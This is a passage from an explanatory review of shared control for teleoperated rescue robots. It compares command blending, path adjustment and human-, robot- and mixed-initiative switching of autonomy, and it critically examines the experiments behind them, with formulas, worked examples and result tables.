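Participants rated how much in control they felt only in the second experiment, which compared displays rather than modes. All 64 drove in safe mode for three minutes to map as much of the maze as they could. Half saw live video, and the other half saw a three-dimensional map built from the robot's own readings. The map users made fewer errors (11.0 against 14.3) and explored about as much. They rated their control at 7.2 on a scale from 1 to 10, against 7.1 with video. The experiments therefore show that novices searched faster when the robot did more of the steering, but they don't show whether novices felt less in control.

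### Mixing two commands

In blending, the robot carries out a weighted average of two commands. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, write it as

**executed command = (1 − a) × operator's command + a × robot's command**

The weight a lies between 0, where the operator drives alone, and 1, where the robot ignores the operator. They argue that a should depend on how confident the software is that it has guessed the operator's goal. One simple measure assumes that a guess is more likely to be right the closer the robot gets to the guessed goal:

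**confidence = 1 − (distance to the guessed goal ÷ D)**

Beyond the distance D, confidence is zero. Suppose D is 5 metres and the software predicts that the operator is heading for a doorway on the left, but the operator has noticed something on the right. The operator steers right at 10 degrees per second, while the software's command is to turn left at 20. If a equals the confidence, then 4 metres from the doorway a is 0.2, and the robot turns right at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 degrees per second, more slowly than the operator asked. At 2 metres a is 0.6 and the result is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8, so the robot turns left at 8 degrees per second although the operator is steering right.

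Dragan and Srinivasa compared two rules for setting a. Under the timid rule, a rises with the robot's confidence but never passes a cap. With a cap of 0.3, the robot in the example would still turn right at 2 metres, but only at 1 degree per second. Under the aggressive rule, the robot takes over completely once its confidence passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it would turn left at the full 20 degrees per second.

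In the robot-arm experiment mentioned earlier, eight students tried both rules while reaching for one of two objects. Tasks took about 28 seconds on average, and they took 30 seconds longer when the robot guessed the wrong object than when it guessed the right one. The aggressive rule was slower overall, but the researchers had made the robot guess wrongly in half the tasks. They estimate that aggressive help would save time if the robot were wrong in fewer than 16% of cases, though this figure is rough because so few people took part.

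The simplest guess is the nearest goal, but this ignores where the operator has come from. A better method compares how far out of the way the robot has gone for each possible goal:

**detour = distance driven + distance still to go − direct distance from the start**

Suppose the robot has driven 4 metres. Doorway A is now 3 metres away and was 5 metres from the start, so reaching it by this route means a detour of 4 + 3 − 5 = 2 metres. Doorway B is 4.2 metres away and was 8 metres from the start, so the detour is only 0.2 metres. B is therefore more likely to be the goal, even though A is nearer. On the students' recorded movements, a method of this kind identified the right object much earlier than the nearest-object rule did.

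Neither method helps if the operator's real goal is not on the software's list, which is likely in a collapsed building. The best guess may then look convincing only because the alternatives are worse. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) addresses this by basing the strength of assistance on how well the operator's movements fit the best guess.

Other designs respond directly to the operator's commands. *BlenDAgger* (2026), a method for correcting a robot while it learns a task, gives the person more control when the person's and the software's commands point in different directions, when the software is uncertain, or when the person pushes hard. With the legged robot in *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025), the software's weight was 0.3 and dropped to 0.1 whenever the operator moved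 the joystick. Nine of ten users said they would prefer this to full manual control for long periods, such as eight hours a day, but the study found no significant gain in safety.

A fixed weight can also work well. Pappas, Chiou and colleagues (2020), in *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots*, set it to 0.5 in a simulated disaster site. Their software looked for clear ground ahead and left the general direction to the operator, without guessing a goal. Three expert operators drove with a one-second delay on their commands and only 2.5 video frames per second. With blending they took 158 seconds on average, against 205 by hand, and had 0.25 collisions per run instead of 2.8. By hand they often overcorrected because they couldn't see the effect of a command in time. The result is encouraging for rescue work, where bad links are common, but the statistical tests treat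 12 pairs of runs by three people as if they were independent.

Averaging two safe steering commands can produce an unsafe one. If the operator steers right around a pillar at 20 degrees per second and the software steers left at the same rate, a weight of 0.5 sends the robot straight into the pillar. Software can prevent this by checking the blended command for collisions, but many blending methods don't do this properly, according to Kalliokoski, Sakcak and colleagues (2022) in *HI-DWA*.

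### Shifting the path

*HI-DWA* used a simulated telepresence robot, a camera on wheels that lets someone attend a meeting remotely. The robot drove itself to the meeting room, and the user could push a joystick to change its course. The software checked many combinations of speed and turning rate, discarded those that would cause a collision, and scored the rest. While the user was pushing the joystick, combinations far from the user's command scored worse.

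Thirty-two people compared shared steering with switching, in which they pressed a button to take over the driving completely. Sharing was faster (172 seconds against 187) and 22 people found it easier, but only half preferred it. Of the 16 who preferred switching, 10 cited having more control, and one described sharing as "a constant struggle".

Users struggled with the robot because their steering had only a brief effect. Two seconds after the user let go of the joystick, the robot went back to following its own path. Someone who had steered around a pothole that the robot couldn't detect might then see it turn back towards the hole. Users also couldn't stop the robot. Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing but Not Caring*, describe the complaint as a feeling of "fighting against the robot", and they redesigned the system to remove it.

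In the new version the user changes the planned path instead of the steering. The user holds a trigger, pushes the joystick sideways and lets go. A half push moves the desired path 2.5 metres to that side. The software gives a strip of ground there a lower penalty than its surroundings, and the planner looks for the route to the goal with the lowest total penalty. The shift therefore remains after the user lets go. Known obstacles keep the highest penalty, so the user can't push the route through one. The user can slow or stop the robot with a separate lever.

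Kalliokoski and colleagues tested the redesign against switching in two studies, each with 20 people from the University of Oulu's campus and the local community. Participants wore virtual-reality headsets and guided a simulated robot through a forest, where they had to keep it away from toxic pools it couldn't detect. Their commands took effect after a one-second delay. In the second study, they also had to report the animals they saw.

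| | Study 1: path adjustment | Study 1: switching | Study 2: path adjustment | Study 2: switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load (weighted NASA-TLX) | 48.5 | 50.9 | 50.6 | 50.3 |
| Time (seconds) | 283 | 287 | 324 | 335 |
| Feeling of control (rating) | 5.30 | 5.10 | 5.45 | 5.65 |
| People who preferred it | 9 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

These differences were not statistically significant, nor was the difference in exposure to the pools. A further analysis mostly favoured the two methods being about equal over the studies being too small to detect a difference. Path adjustment was as efficient as switching but did not reduce the load, even with the second task.

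The studies don't show whether the redesign ended the feeling of fighting the robot, because nobody compared it with the old version. Some people who preferred switching still said it gave them more control. Others found path adjustment easier with the delay, since they didn't have to time each turn. The participants were members of the public using a telepresence robot, with at most five minutes of practice per method. Trained operators with a tracked robot on rubble might respond differently.

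Path adjustment looks much better when compared with fully manual driving. In *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) had ten people guide a real robot in a task modelled on search and rescue. The robot headed for a final destination, such as a supply station, while the operator looked for stops along the way, such as victims, and steered towards them. The software used the joystick movements to predict a cone-shaped area where the operator wanted to go next, then planned a new path through it.

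This cut steering time by 60.4% compared with manual control, but by only 10.1% compared with a simpler form of sharing. Much of the saving seems to come from letting the robot drive itself at all, which would explain why Kalliokoski and colleagues found no advantage over switching. The method needs a map of the site in advance, which rescuers in a collapsed building seldom have.

### Obstacles the operator means to touch

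A safeguard that prevents all contact also prevents the robot from pushing a door open. The Idaho team met this problem at a rescue robot competition in 2002. *Dynamic-Autonomy for Urban Search and Rescue*, by Bruemmer, Dudenhoeffer and Marble, describes a robot that estimated unexpected resistance from its battery current, acceleration and wheel movement. The operator could override the collision protection to push a chair or a door, and set the resistance at which the robot would stop, so that it could use some force without straining against a wall.

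The software sometimes detects an obstacle where there is none. Feng and colleagues point out that methods that rely on shape alone may class bushes as obstacles because they stick up from the ground. A safeguarded robot stops in front of the bush, and the operator knows that something has blocked the command. A blended robot may swerve instead. If the software had marked the fallen door in the corridor as an obstacle, an operator using Kalliokoski and colleagues' path adjustment could shift the route to either side of the door but never over it. A rescue robot with any of these methods therefore needs a quick way back to manual control.

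### Who made the robot turn?

An operator who pushes right and sees the robot go left may suspect the video delay, a slipping track or the software. In an early Idaho test, some people were confused when the robot, in shared mode, began to free itself from an obstacle on its own. Video of the runs showed operator and robot working against each other. The team changed the software to require the operator's permission first, which takes a moment but makes it clear why the robot is moving.

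People can also fail to notice that they have lost control. Some of Dragan and Srinivasa's participants followed the robot arm's motion without realising they were no longer directing it, and thought it matched what they wanted very well. This is pleasant when the robot guesses the operator's goal correctly, but on rubble, an operator who believes they are steering may be slow to take over when the robot heads for the wrong gap.

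Sharing control can add to the operator's load at first. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), people controlled two robot arms, and those without help initially reported less mental and physical load than both groups with help. The paper attributes this to the effort of learning how the assistance behaves. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026), participants were split between preferring no help and preferring help with built-in safety limits. Other forms of sharing got more mixed ratings, and people felt less in control when the help departed from what they intended. A short trial could therefore make sharing look worse than it would after a week of practice, though practice won't help much if the robot keeps misjudging what the operator intends.

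### Does a harder task call for more help?

Results conflict on whether to give operators more help as the task gets harder. In *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver* (Olatunji, Potenza and colleagues, 2021), 20 people inspected a mock apartment with a telepresence robot. In one mode, they steered while the robot slowed down near obstacles. In the other, they picked a destination and the robot drove there. The easy task was to find and greet a resident, played by another robot. The hard task was to check things such as whether the front door was closed and whether anything on the floor could cause a fall.

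On a scale from 1 to 5, frustration in the easy task was 2.00 with guarded steering and 1.47 when the robot drove itself. In the hard task the order reversed, with 1.75 for guarded steering and 2.32 for self-driving. People's ratings of their own success reversed in the same way, but task completion did not follow this pattern. In the easy task, 19 people finished with guarded steering and 17 with self-driving. In the hard task, 10 finished with guarded steering and 11 with self-driving. The comparison is less clear because people in the self-driving mode could return to steering, and nine did so in the hard task.

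The table sets this beside the other experiments that varied the difficulty.

| Experiment | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, right guess | Timid and aggressive help about equally fast | Aggressive help faster |
| Robot arm, wrong guess | Timid help faster | Timid help faster |
| Idaho search | More objects found in shared than in safe mode | Search finished sooner in shared mode |
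| Telepresence in the forest | No clear difference between path adjustment and switching | No clear difference |
| Apartment inspection | Self-driving less frustrating | Guarded steering less frustrating |

The results conflict partly because the two tasks were "harder" in different ways. For the robot arm, the hard object was at the edge of what people could reach with the controls, but the goal was simple. Strong help saves time in that case, provided the robot guesses the goal correctly. In the apartment, the movement was no more difficult than before, but people had more to look at and more places to stop. Driving straight to a destination suits such a task less well, which may also have been a problem in the NIFTi tunnel.

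A rescue often combines difficult steering with frequent changes of direction. For example, it is hard to steer a robot through a narrow gap with delayed video, but when searching the room behind it, the operator needs to turn whenever something catches their eye. A fixed weight on the robot's steering input that is high enough to help in the gap would probably get in the way in the room.

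## Switching between manual and autonomous driving during a mission

Either the operator or the software can drive the robot at a given time, instead of both sending commands at once. For example, the robot could drive itself through a narrow gap, then let the operator steer in the room beyond. This keeps the operator and the software from giving the robot conflicting commands at the same moment. But someone has to decide when to switch, and operators may care a good deal about who that is.

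### Who can change the level of autonomy

Under human-initiative switching, only the operator can change the level of autonomy, usually by pressing a button. Under robot-initiative switching, only the robot's software can. Under mixed-initiative switching, either can, and each can undo the other's last change.

Suppose a robot driving itself along a corridor stops at a fallen door. With human-initiative switching, it stays there until the operator notices and takes over. With robot-initiative switching, the software detects the lack of progress, sounds an alarm and hands over the controls. But if the operator sees a hand among the bricks while the robot is making good progress, the operator can't take over to look. With mixed-initiative switching, the operator can take over at once, but the software may then take control back because stopping to look also counts as a lack of progress.

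Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin give a practical reason for letting software switch driving modes: the operator may be unable to, because the link has failed or the operator is incapacitated. Their experiments covered ordinary driving with distractions but did not test such emergencies.

### Operators with a switch of their own

Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, compared human-initiative switching with manual driving and with autonomous driving. They had usable data from 23 people, who drove a simulated wheeled robot through an 11 by 13.5 metre maze and back. Everyone used all three modes, in varying order. In the autonomous mode, they clicked destinations on a complete map and the robot drove to them.

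In one area of the maze, the researchers added noise to the laser readings to hamper the robot when it was driving itself. In another, to distract the operator, they handed over ten cards, each showing two three-dimensional objects, and asked whether the objects were identical. Participants had to give the cards priority over driving. In pilot runs without that instruction, people had ignored the cards or guessed so they could keep steering.

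| | Manual | Autonomous | Operator switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (seconds) | 429.6 | 483.9 | 413.6 |
| Collisions per run | 2.43 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Time per set of cards (seconds) | 41.7 | 39.5 | 39.3 |
| Load (NASA-TLX) | 47.8 | 35.2 | 41.4 |

Switching was significantly faster than either single mode, but it saved only 16 seconds, or about 4%, compared with manual driving. The larger benefit was that collisions fell by about three quarters. Recordings showed that most collisions in manual driving happened when people tried to steer and do the cards at the same time. Card times did not differ significantly between the three modes.

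The course was well suited to switching because the robot and the operator had trouble on different stretches, so there was always a better driver to switch to. In a real building, smoke could block the robot's laser just as the incident commander calls the operator on the radio, and then neither would drive well.

In the doctoral thesis *Flexible Robotic Control via Co-operation*, Chiou (2017) analysed how the participants used the button. They switched modes 9.78 times per run on average and let the robot drive 62.7% of the time, a much larger share than in the NIFTi tunnel, where firefighters mostly drove by hand. The participants had less reason to take over because the maze robot had a complete map and a reliable autonomous mode outside the noisy area, and nobody's life depended on the search.

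Participants who switched more often were not significantly faster, and neither were those who let the robot drive more. One participant switched 37 times, taking over at almost every corner because the robot seemed to handle corners badly. Others anticipated trouble and switched before the cards appeared or before the robot reached an awkward spot. Chiou concludes that operators switch because they prefer one mode, expect a problem, or see that performance has already dropped.

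The autonomous mode had the lowest workload, but it was not the one participants liked best. It scored 35.2 on NASA-TLX, against 41.4 with switching, and Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues suggest that deciding when to switch takes some effort. Participants described switching as "more stressful and demanding" but also "more fun", because they felt more involved, and many strongly preferred it.

### How software can tell that a driver is struggling

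Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin designed their switcher to respond to a drop in performance, the easiest of the three reasons to calculate. A planning program runs in the background whoever is driving. It knows the destination, the map and the robot's position, but not about sensor noise or obstacles missing from the map. From these it calculates how fast the robot should be moving along the best path. The switcher compares this with the robot's actual speed:

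**error = expected speed − actual speed**

The largest possible error is 0.1 metres per second, although the robot's top speed is 0.4. The robot can gain only 0.1 metres per second at a time, so the planner's expected speed for a stationary robot never exceeds that.

A single large error means little, since a robot may pause for a moment at a corner. The software therefore keeps a running average in which the latest error counts for 6% and the previous average for 94%:

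**E(t) = 0.06 × e(t) + 0.94 × E(t−1)**

Here e(t) is the latest error and E(t) is the new average. In the first version, which Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin describe in a preprint, the software switched between manual and autonomous driving whenever the average exceeded 0.07 metres per second. Suppose the average is zero when the operator puts down the joystick to answer the radio. The robot stops, and the error stays at 0.1 metres per second.

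| Updates since the robot stopped | Average error (metres per second) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0060 |
| 5 | 0.0266 |
| 10 | 0.0461 |
| 19 | 0.0691 |
| 20 | 0.0710 |

The average passes the limit at the 20th update, and the robot starts to drive itself. At ten updates a second, this would take two seconds. If the robot had started moving properly after five updates, the average would have peaked at 0.0266 and the operator would have kept control. A constant error of 0.07 or less would never cause a switch.

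The researchers did not choose the 6% and the 0.07 by hand. They replayed the runs from the 2016 experiment with many combinations of the two settings and checked how well the software's proposed switches matched the ones people had made. They scored each combination by

**cost = total timing error + (number of unmatched switches × penalty)**

A proposed switch was unmatched if the operator had not switched within 5 seconds of it. Suppose an operator switched at 40 and 95 seconds, the software proposed switches at 42, 94 and 120 seconds, and the penalty for each unmatched proposal was 10. The timing errors of 2 and 1 seconds, plus the penalty for the proposal at 120 seconds, give a score of 13. The researchers kept the combination with the lowest total score over all participants.

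### Why the first version switched too often

In a pilot experiment, the first version switched far too often. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin call it "oversensitive" and intrusive. It reacted to slow progress whatever the cause. An operator backing out of a corner produces the same maximum error as one who has abandoned the robot, but taking control from an operator in mid-manoeuvre could cause a collision.

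The tuning may have contributed to the problem. It set the software to copy the participants' switches, but some of those were habitual, like the many made by the person who took over at the corners. Harmless delays would also exceed a limit low enough to match such switches.

The second version uses fuzzy logic, a method in which a value can belong partly to two categories. An average error of 0.07, for example, counts as two-thirds "medium" and one-quarter "large". The software then applies three rules:

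- If the error is small or medium, leave the current driver in control.
- If the error is large and the robot is not reversing, change drivers.
- If the error is large and the robot is reversing, leave the current driver in control.

The switcher follows the rule that applies most strongly. At 0.07, "medium" outweighs "large", so control doesn't switch. By the published curves, "large" overtakes "medium" at about 0.074. An abandoned robot would reach that level after 22 updates, only two more than before, so the fuzzy categories alone can't have delayed switching much. The exception for reversing probably helped more, because it protects a driver who is trying to free the robot.

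The rules work in both directions. If noise stops the robot while it is driving itself, the same large error switches control to the operator. Switching assumes that the other driver can do better and is willing to take over.

### The simulated maze and a seven-month gap

For the first test of this switcher, 16 of the participants from 2016 returned to the same simulated maze. They drove once with mixed-initiative and once with robot-initiative switching, in varying order. Each switch by the software came with a message on the screen, a synthetic voice and an alarm like an aircraft's engine-failure warning. The researchers took the human-initiative results from the same people's earlier runs.

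| | Human-initiative | Mixed-initiative | Robot-initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (seconds) | 418.5 | 374.2 | 392.3 |
| Collisions per run | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Time per set of cards (seconds) | 40.0 | 34.5 | 33.2 |
| Load (NASA-TLX) | 43.6 | 33.2 | 28.9 |
| Switches per run | 10.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 |

Mixed-initiative switching was the fastest, and robot-initiative switching had the lowest load. Human-initiative switching was significantly worse than both in load, time and cards. Collisions did not differ significantly.

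The weakness is that the human-initiative runs took place seven months earlier, so every participant had already practised the maze and the card task before trying the new modes. Varying the order of the two new modes couldn't correct for that. Practice would make people faster at both tasks and could make the whole run feel easier. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin acknowledge this but argue that seven months is a long time. They add that robot-initiative switching also beat human-initiative switching, although participants couldn't use any skill in timing their own switches there. But participants could still have become better at steering, at the card task or at finding their way.

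The number of switches is another reason for caution. In mixed-initiative mode, the software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches per run, and the operators made the rest. To explain the whole gain of 44 seconds over human-initiative switching, each software switch would have had to save about 34 seconds. A set of cards took about that long, so this is possible only if the robot would otherwise have stood still for the entire set each time. It seems more likely that practice explains part of the gain.

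The software may also have helped without acting, by reassuring participants. Most said they trusted it to take over if necessary, and one remarked that even a neglected robot would "at least" do "something meaningful". Someone who believes this can concentrate on the cards without worrying about the robot. Practice and reassurance would have effects in the same direction, so the experiment can't separate them.

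The comparison between mixed- and robot-initiative switching is much fairer, because the same people tried both in the same experiment. Letting people switch for themselves saved 18 seconds but raised their workload by about 4 points, a difference on the border of statistical significance. They also made many more switches than the software did when it alone controlled switching. Those who had switched often in 2016 did so again seven months later, which suggests much of the switching reflected personal style.

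### A real robot in an office building

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin then tested a real wheeled robot on a floor of a university building with a corridor, two offices and an open space. Twelve volunteers, eight of whom had taken part before, operated it from another room. Each tried manual driving, human-initiative switching and mixed-initiative switching. The order varied, so practice no longer favoured one mode.

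In a task that resembled a search, participants drove to three places in a set order and had to find one victim and one hazard sign at each. A toy meerkat stood for a living victim and a teddy bear for a dead one. After leaving each place, participants sketched on a floor plan where the victim and the hazard were, the victim's state, the hazard's type, and which way the robot had come. This sketching was the second task, and it is close to what rescue teams ask of their operators.

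The robot also faced more realistic problems. A box that wasn't on the map narrowed the entrance to one office. Shiny surfaces deflected the laser beams, and weak Wi-Fi in another part of the course delayed the video and the commands.

| | Manual | Human-initiative | Mixed-initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (seconds) | 366.3 | 327.9 | 349.5 |
| Collisions per run | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Sketching time (seconds) | 60.3 | 54.0 | 54.8 |
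| Sketching errors | 1.42 | 0.83 | 1.50 |
| Load (NASA-TLX) | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| Switches per run | – | 9.1 | 15.1 |

Human-initiative switching was 38 seconds faster than manual driving and reduced the load by 13 points, and both differences were significant. This is better evidence for switching than either simulation, because it comes from a real robot with real sensor and link problems. However, the experiment was small, the participants were computer science students and staff, and the robot drove on a flat floor.

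Mixed-initiative switching no longer had the advantage it had shown in the maze. Its time did not differ significantly from that of either other method, and its load was about the same as with human-initiative switching. With only 12 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference, but the participants' comments and the number of switches suggest that something went wrong.

### The conflict for control

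The software was designed on the assumption that operators would drive more or less straight to the next destination, but they often had good reasons not to. Some moved closer to a hazard sign to read it or to see it in better light, and others needed time to squeeze the robot past the box. The software classed both as poor progress towards the goal and took over. The operator, who hadn't finished, took control back, and the two could go on overriding each other. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin call this the conflict for control.

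In mixed-initiative mode the software made 3.4 switches per run, so the operators must have made about 11.7, compared with 9.1 when only they could switch. The extra 2.6 are roughly what one would expect if operators often reversed the software's decisions. Runs in which the software switched more often also took longer, perhaps because the conflict slowed operators down, or because the software stepped in more often for operators who were already slow.

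After each switch, the software waited a couple of seconds before it could switch again, but reading a sign takes longer than that. Many participants said they generally trusted the software, yet felt unable to drive freely and sometimes found it intrusive. Some thought it unnecessary because pressing the button themselves was easy enough.

This objection differs from the complaints about slow or unreliable autonomy in the NIFTi tunnel. The robot could drive itself to the middle of the office, but the operator no longer wanted to go there. A better navigation program would not reduce the problem, and might encourage designers to let the software take over sooner. In shared control, an operator can usually keep some influence by pushing the stick, whereas a switch to autonomous driving takes the steering away completely.

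Such conflicts are likely during a search, because operators can't always tell in advance what they will want to look at. The switcher also depends on a map and a fixed destination.

### Teaching the software when to leave the operator alone

Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, tried to reduce the conflict by giving the software more information about the operator. A webcam shows whether the operator is facing the screen. Another program estimates where the operator is heading, from the robot's angle and the length of the path to each possible goal. The software then works through a ranked list and obeys the first rule that applies:

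1. If the operator is looking away and the robot is driving itself, leave it in control.
2. If the operator is looking away during manual driving, let the robot take over, unless it is standing still while the operator explores.
3. If the operator is exploring by hand, don't interfere.
4. Otherwise, use the earlier rules about the error and reversing.

The order of the rules determines who has control. An operator who drives up to a hazard sign and studies it on the screen would have a large error, so the old switcher would give control to the robot. The new switcher puts the rule about exploring before the rules about error, so the operator keeps control. The rule about safety ranks above them all, so the robot takes over if the operator turns away while it is still moving.

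Thirteen people tested the old and new switchers in a simulated disaster site. They had to inspect five points in two areas on the way to the finish while mental rotation tasks distracted them. Participants and experimenters reported when they thought a conflict had occurred.

| | Old switcher | Hierarchical switcher |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts noted by experimenters | 9.92 | 4.77 |
| Conflicts reported by participants | 9.00 | 3.85 |
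| Collisions per run | 1.23 | 0.23 |
| Switches by the software | 11.62 | 5.54 |
| All switches | 28.15 | 16.38 |
| Time (seconds) | 283 | 272 |
| Load (NASA-TLX) | 43.7 | 40.0 |

Conflicts, switches and collisions all fell significantly with the new switcher. The paper gives a p-value of 0.23 for collisions, but its test statistic corresponds to 0.023. Ten participants had no collisions with the new switcher, compared with five with the old one. Participants blamed conflicts for most of their collisions, which makes sense in a tight space where control keeps switching between the operator and the robot. Time and load did not change significantly.

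The old switcher intervened 11.6 times per run here, where people had the most to inspect, compared with 1.3 times in the maze and 3.4 in the office building. The courses and participants differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that tests on simple driving can greatly understate how often a switcher will intervene in a search.

The new switcher still produced nearly five conflicts in a run of four and a half minutes. It also relies on prior knowledge of the area to detect that an operator is exploring. It may therefore avoid interfering with an operator who stops at a known point of interest but not with one who has just noticed a hand in an unexpected place, when interference would do most harm. Because Panagopoulos and colleagues compared it only with the older switcher, the experiment doesn't show that it is any better than letting the operator choose when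 to switch.

Other designs require the operator and the software to agree before control switches between them. In a design by Owan and colleagues, described by Panagopoulos and colleagues, either can propose a switch, but the other must consent. In another, the two negotiate, and each yields more easily as time passes. Requiring consent would protect an operator from a switch in the middle of a manoeuvre. However, an operator who has lost the link or is absorbed in a radio call can't consent, and that is when it is most useful for the software to initiate a switch.

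### Lower load or a say in the matter

Robot-initiative switching had the lowest workload in the maze, with a NASA-TLX score of 28.9, probably because participants did not have to decide when to switch. They drove only when the software switched to manual control. Judged by NASA-TLX alone, the best arrangement would be one in which operators cannot switch modes themselves.

*Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (Arie, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2025) compared human- and robot-initiated switching in a simulated office. Participants either steered the robot or monitored it while it drove, and did another task at the same time. When the robot's software decided when to switch, participants worked more efficiently and had a lower workload, but their situation awareness was worse than when they made the decision themselves.

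The result agrees with the maze experiment on load and efficiency, without comparing new runs with runs from seven months earlier. The finding on awareness needs more caution, because the researchers measured how aware people felt, not whether they could correctly answer questions about the robot's surroundings. People who hand over a decision may only feel less informed. But the loss could plausibly be real, because an operator who decides when to switch has to keep checking what the robot is doing and what lies ahead, which adds to the load but also helps the operator stay aware.

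This matters more in a rescue than in an office. In the corridor, the software would hand over the controls only once the robot was stuck on the fallen door. An operator in charge of switching might have taken over a few metres earlier.

These experiments also didn't test whether operators would accept robot-initiative switching when they have a choice. Volunteers in a study use the mode they are given for a few minutes, whereas a fire crew that dislikes being overruled can turn the automation off. Many participants in 2016 preferred being able to switch modes over the autonomous mode, although the autonomous mode was less demanding. This suggests that people will accept some extra workload to keep some control, as does KHG's interest in functions that an operator can call on when needed.

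The software could also suggest a switch and leave the decision to the operator. Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues mention an early system of this type by Baker and Yanco, who had not tested it in an experiment. A suggestion could draw attention to a robot that has stopped, but it would also interrupt an operator who is studying a sign, and an operator who is busy with the radio might miss it. The software would still have to distinguish an operator who is studying a sign from one who is busy with the radio.

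## Adjusting autonomy to the operator's load, trust and skill

Designers can learn little about the operator from the robot's progress alone, so some measure the operator as well. Their systems adjust the robot's autonomy to how busy or attentive the operator seems, how much they trust the robot, or how skilled they are.

### From a signal to a change in autonomy

Such a system works in a loop. Suppose the incident commander calls while an operator is driving along the corridor with the fallen door.

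1. **Collect signals.** A webcam records that the operator has turned away from the screen.
2. **Estimate the state.** The software concludes that the operator is not attending to the robot.
3. **Decide.** It either lets the robot drive on by itself or leaves things as they are.
4. **Tell the operator.** A tone sounds and the screen shows who is driving.
5. **Check the effect.** The software compares the robot's progress and the operator's state with what they were before.

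The third step is the hardest to justify. Vogl (2026), in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, argues that after a change in an operator is detected, separate evidence is needed to show what caused it, whether it will lead to harm, and whether stepping in would help. Doing nothing should always be an option, since an operator under strain may still be driving well. Vogl also cites a comparison in which heart-rate triggers reassigned tasks more often than performance triggers did, while the benefits varied by task.

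For the last step, Feng and colleagues propose a simple measure of whether tailoring a system to one person is worthwhile. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, it is

**benefit = (personalised score − generic score) ÷ generic score**

If an operator finds eight targets with the generic system and nine with the personalised one, the benefit is 1 ÷ 8, or 12.5%.

### Why help needs two thresholds

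If the software rates the operator's load from 0 to 1 and lets the robot drive whenever the score is above 0.6, readings of 0.58, 0.62, 0.59 and 0.63 would switch control between the operator and the robot three times, although the load has hardly changed. Designers avoid this by adding help only when the score rises above a high threshold, such as 0.7, and withdrawing it only when the score falls below a lower one, such as 0.4.

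The gap between the thresholds also has to allow for how much the help reduces the load. If automatic driving cuts the load from 0.75 to 0.55, a robot with a lower threshold of 0.6 would stop driving as soon as the help worked, and the load would jump back up. With the lower threshold at 0.4, the robot keeps driving until the work itself gets easier. If the threshold is too low, though, the operator may never get control back.

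Thresholds can also be lengths of time. *Adaptive automation* (Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter, 2018) describes a driving simulator in which the software took over the steering once the driver had looked away for 1.5 seconds and gave it back after the driver had looked at the road for 4.5 seconds. The system in *Affective Shared Autonomy* helped only after one second of continuous signs of distress.

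These two systems handle missing readings in opposite ways. When the eye tracker lost track of the driver's eyes, Cabrall and colleagues' software counted this as looking away. In the other system, a long enough gap in the estimates restarts the one-second count. If a rescue operator's face mask interfered with the sensors, the first rule might leave the robot driving itself nearly all the time, and the second might prevent it from ever helping.

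### Estimating attention

*Human operator cognitive availability aware Mixed-Initiative control* (Petousakis, Chiou and colleagues, 2021) added a webcam to Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin's switcher. The software estimates how far the operator's head is turned, and the robot drives itself while the operator looks away.

Eight people tried the old and new switchers in a simulated disaster site. They counted cardboard boxes at set points while answering mental rotation questions on a second screen. For part of the run, sensor noise hampered the robot's autonomous driving while the questions kept the operator busy.

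| | Old switcher | With attention estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Time (seconds) | 242.0 | 243.5 |
| Correct answers | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| Load (raw TLX) | 34.9 | 30.4 |
| Frustration | 33.3 | 27.5 |
| All switches | 6.4 | 5.5 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. During the period of noise, the old switcher handed control to operators who were in the middle of answering a question, which some said frustrated them. The new switcher left the robot in control. That is reasonable in a flat simulated arena, but on rubble it might be better for the robot to stop when its sensor data is bad and the operator is busy.

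Head direction is also a rough guide to attention. An operator can face the screen while thinking about a radio message, or look away from it to discuss the camera image with a teammate.

Even a correct estimate of the operator's state doesn't settle whether to raise or lower the autonomy. Cabrall and colleagues had 31 people steer a simulated car at 70 kilometres per hour and change a CD six times. In the backup mode, the software steered whenever the driver looked away. In another mode, the software normally steered but made the driver take over after looking away, much as some carmakers do to discourage inattention. Drivers accepted the backup mode better and rated its workload the lowest. It also kept the car closer to the middle of the lane than manual driving did. However, the software steered reliably on an empty road, and a robot can't steer as reliably on rubble.

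An operator who has drifted off for lack of work may need more to do, while one who is on the radio needs less, but a webcam would show a turned head in both cases. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a system that estimates controllers' vigilance from brain waves and eye movements and adjusts automation to keep them involved when their main job is to monitor a machine.

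### Estimating trust

No camera can record trust, so OPTIMo, a program that Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek developed at McGill University, infers it from how the robot performs and how the operator reacts. As Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, explains, the program updates its estimate every three seconds on a scale from 0 to 1. It first makes a prediction:

**expected trust = previous trust + bias + a × performance + c × change in performance**

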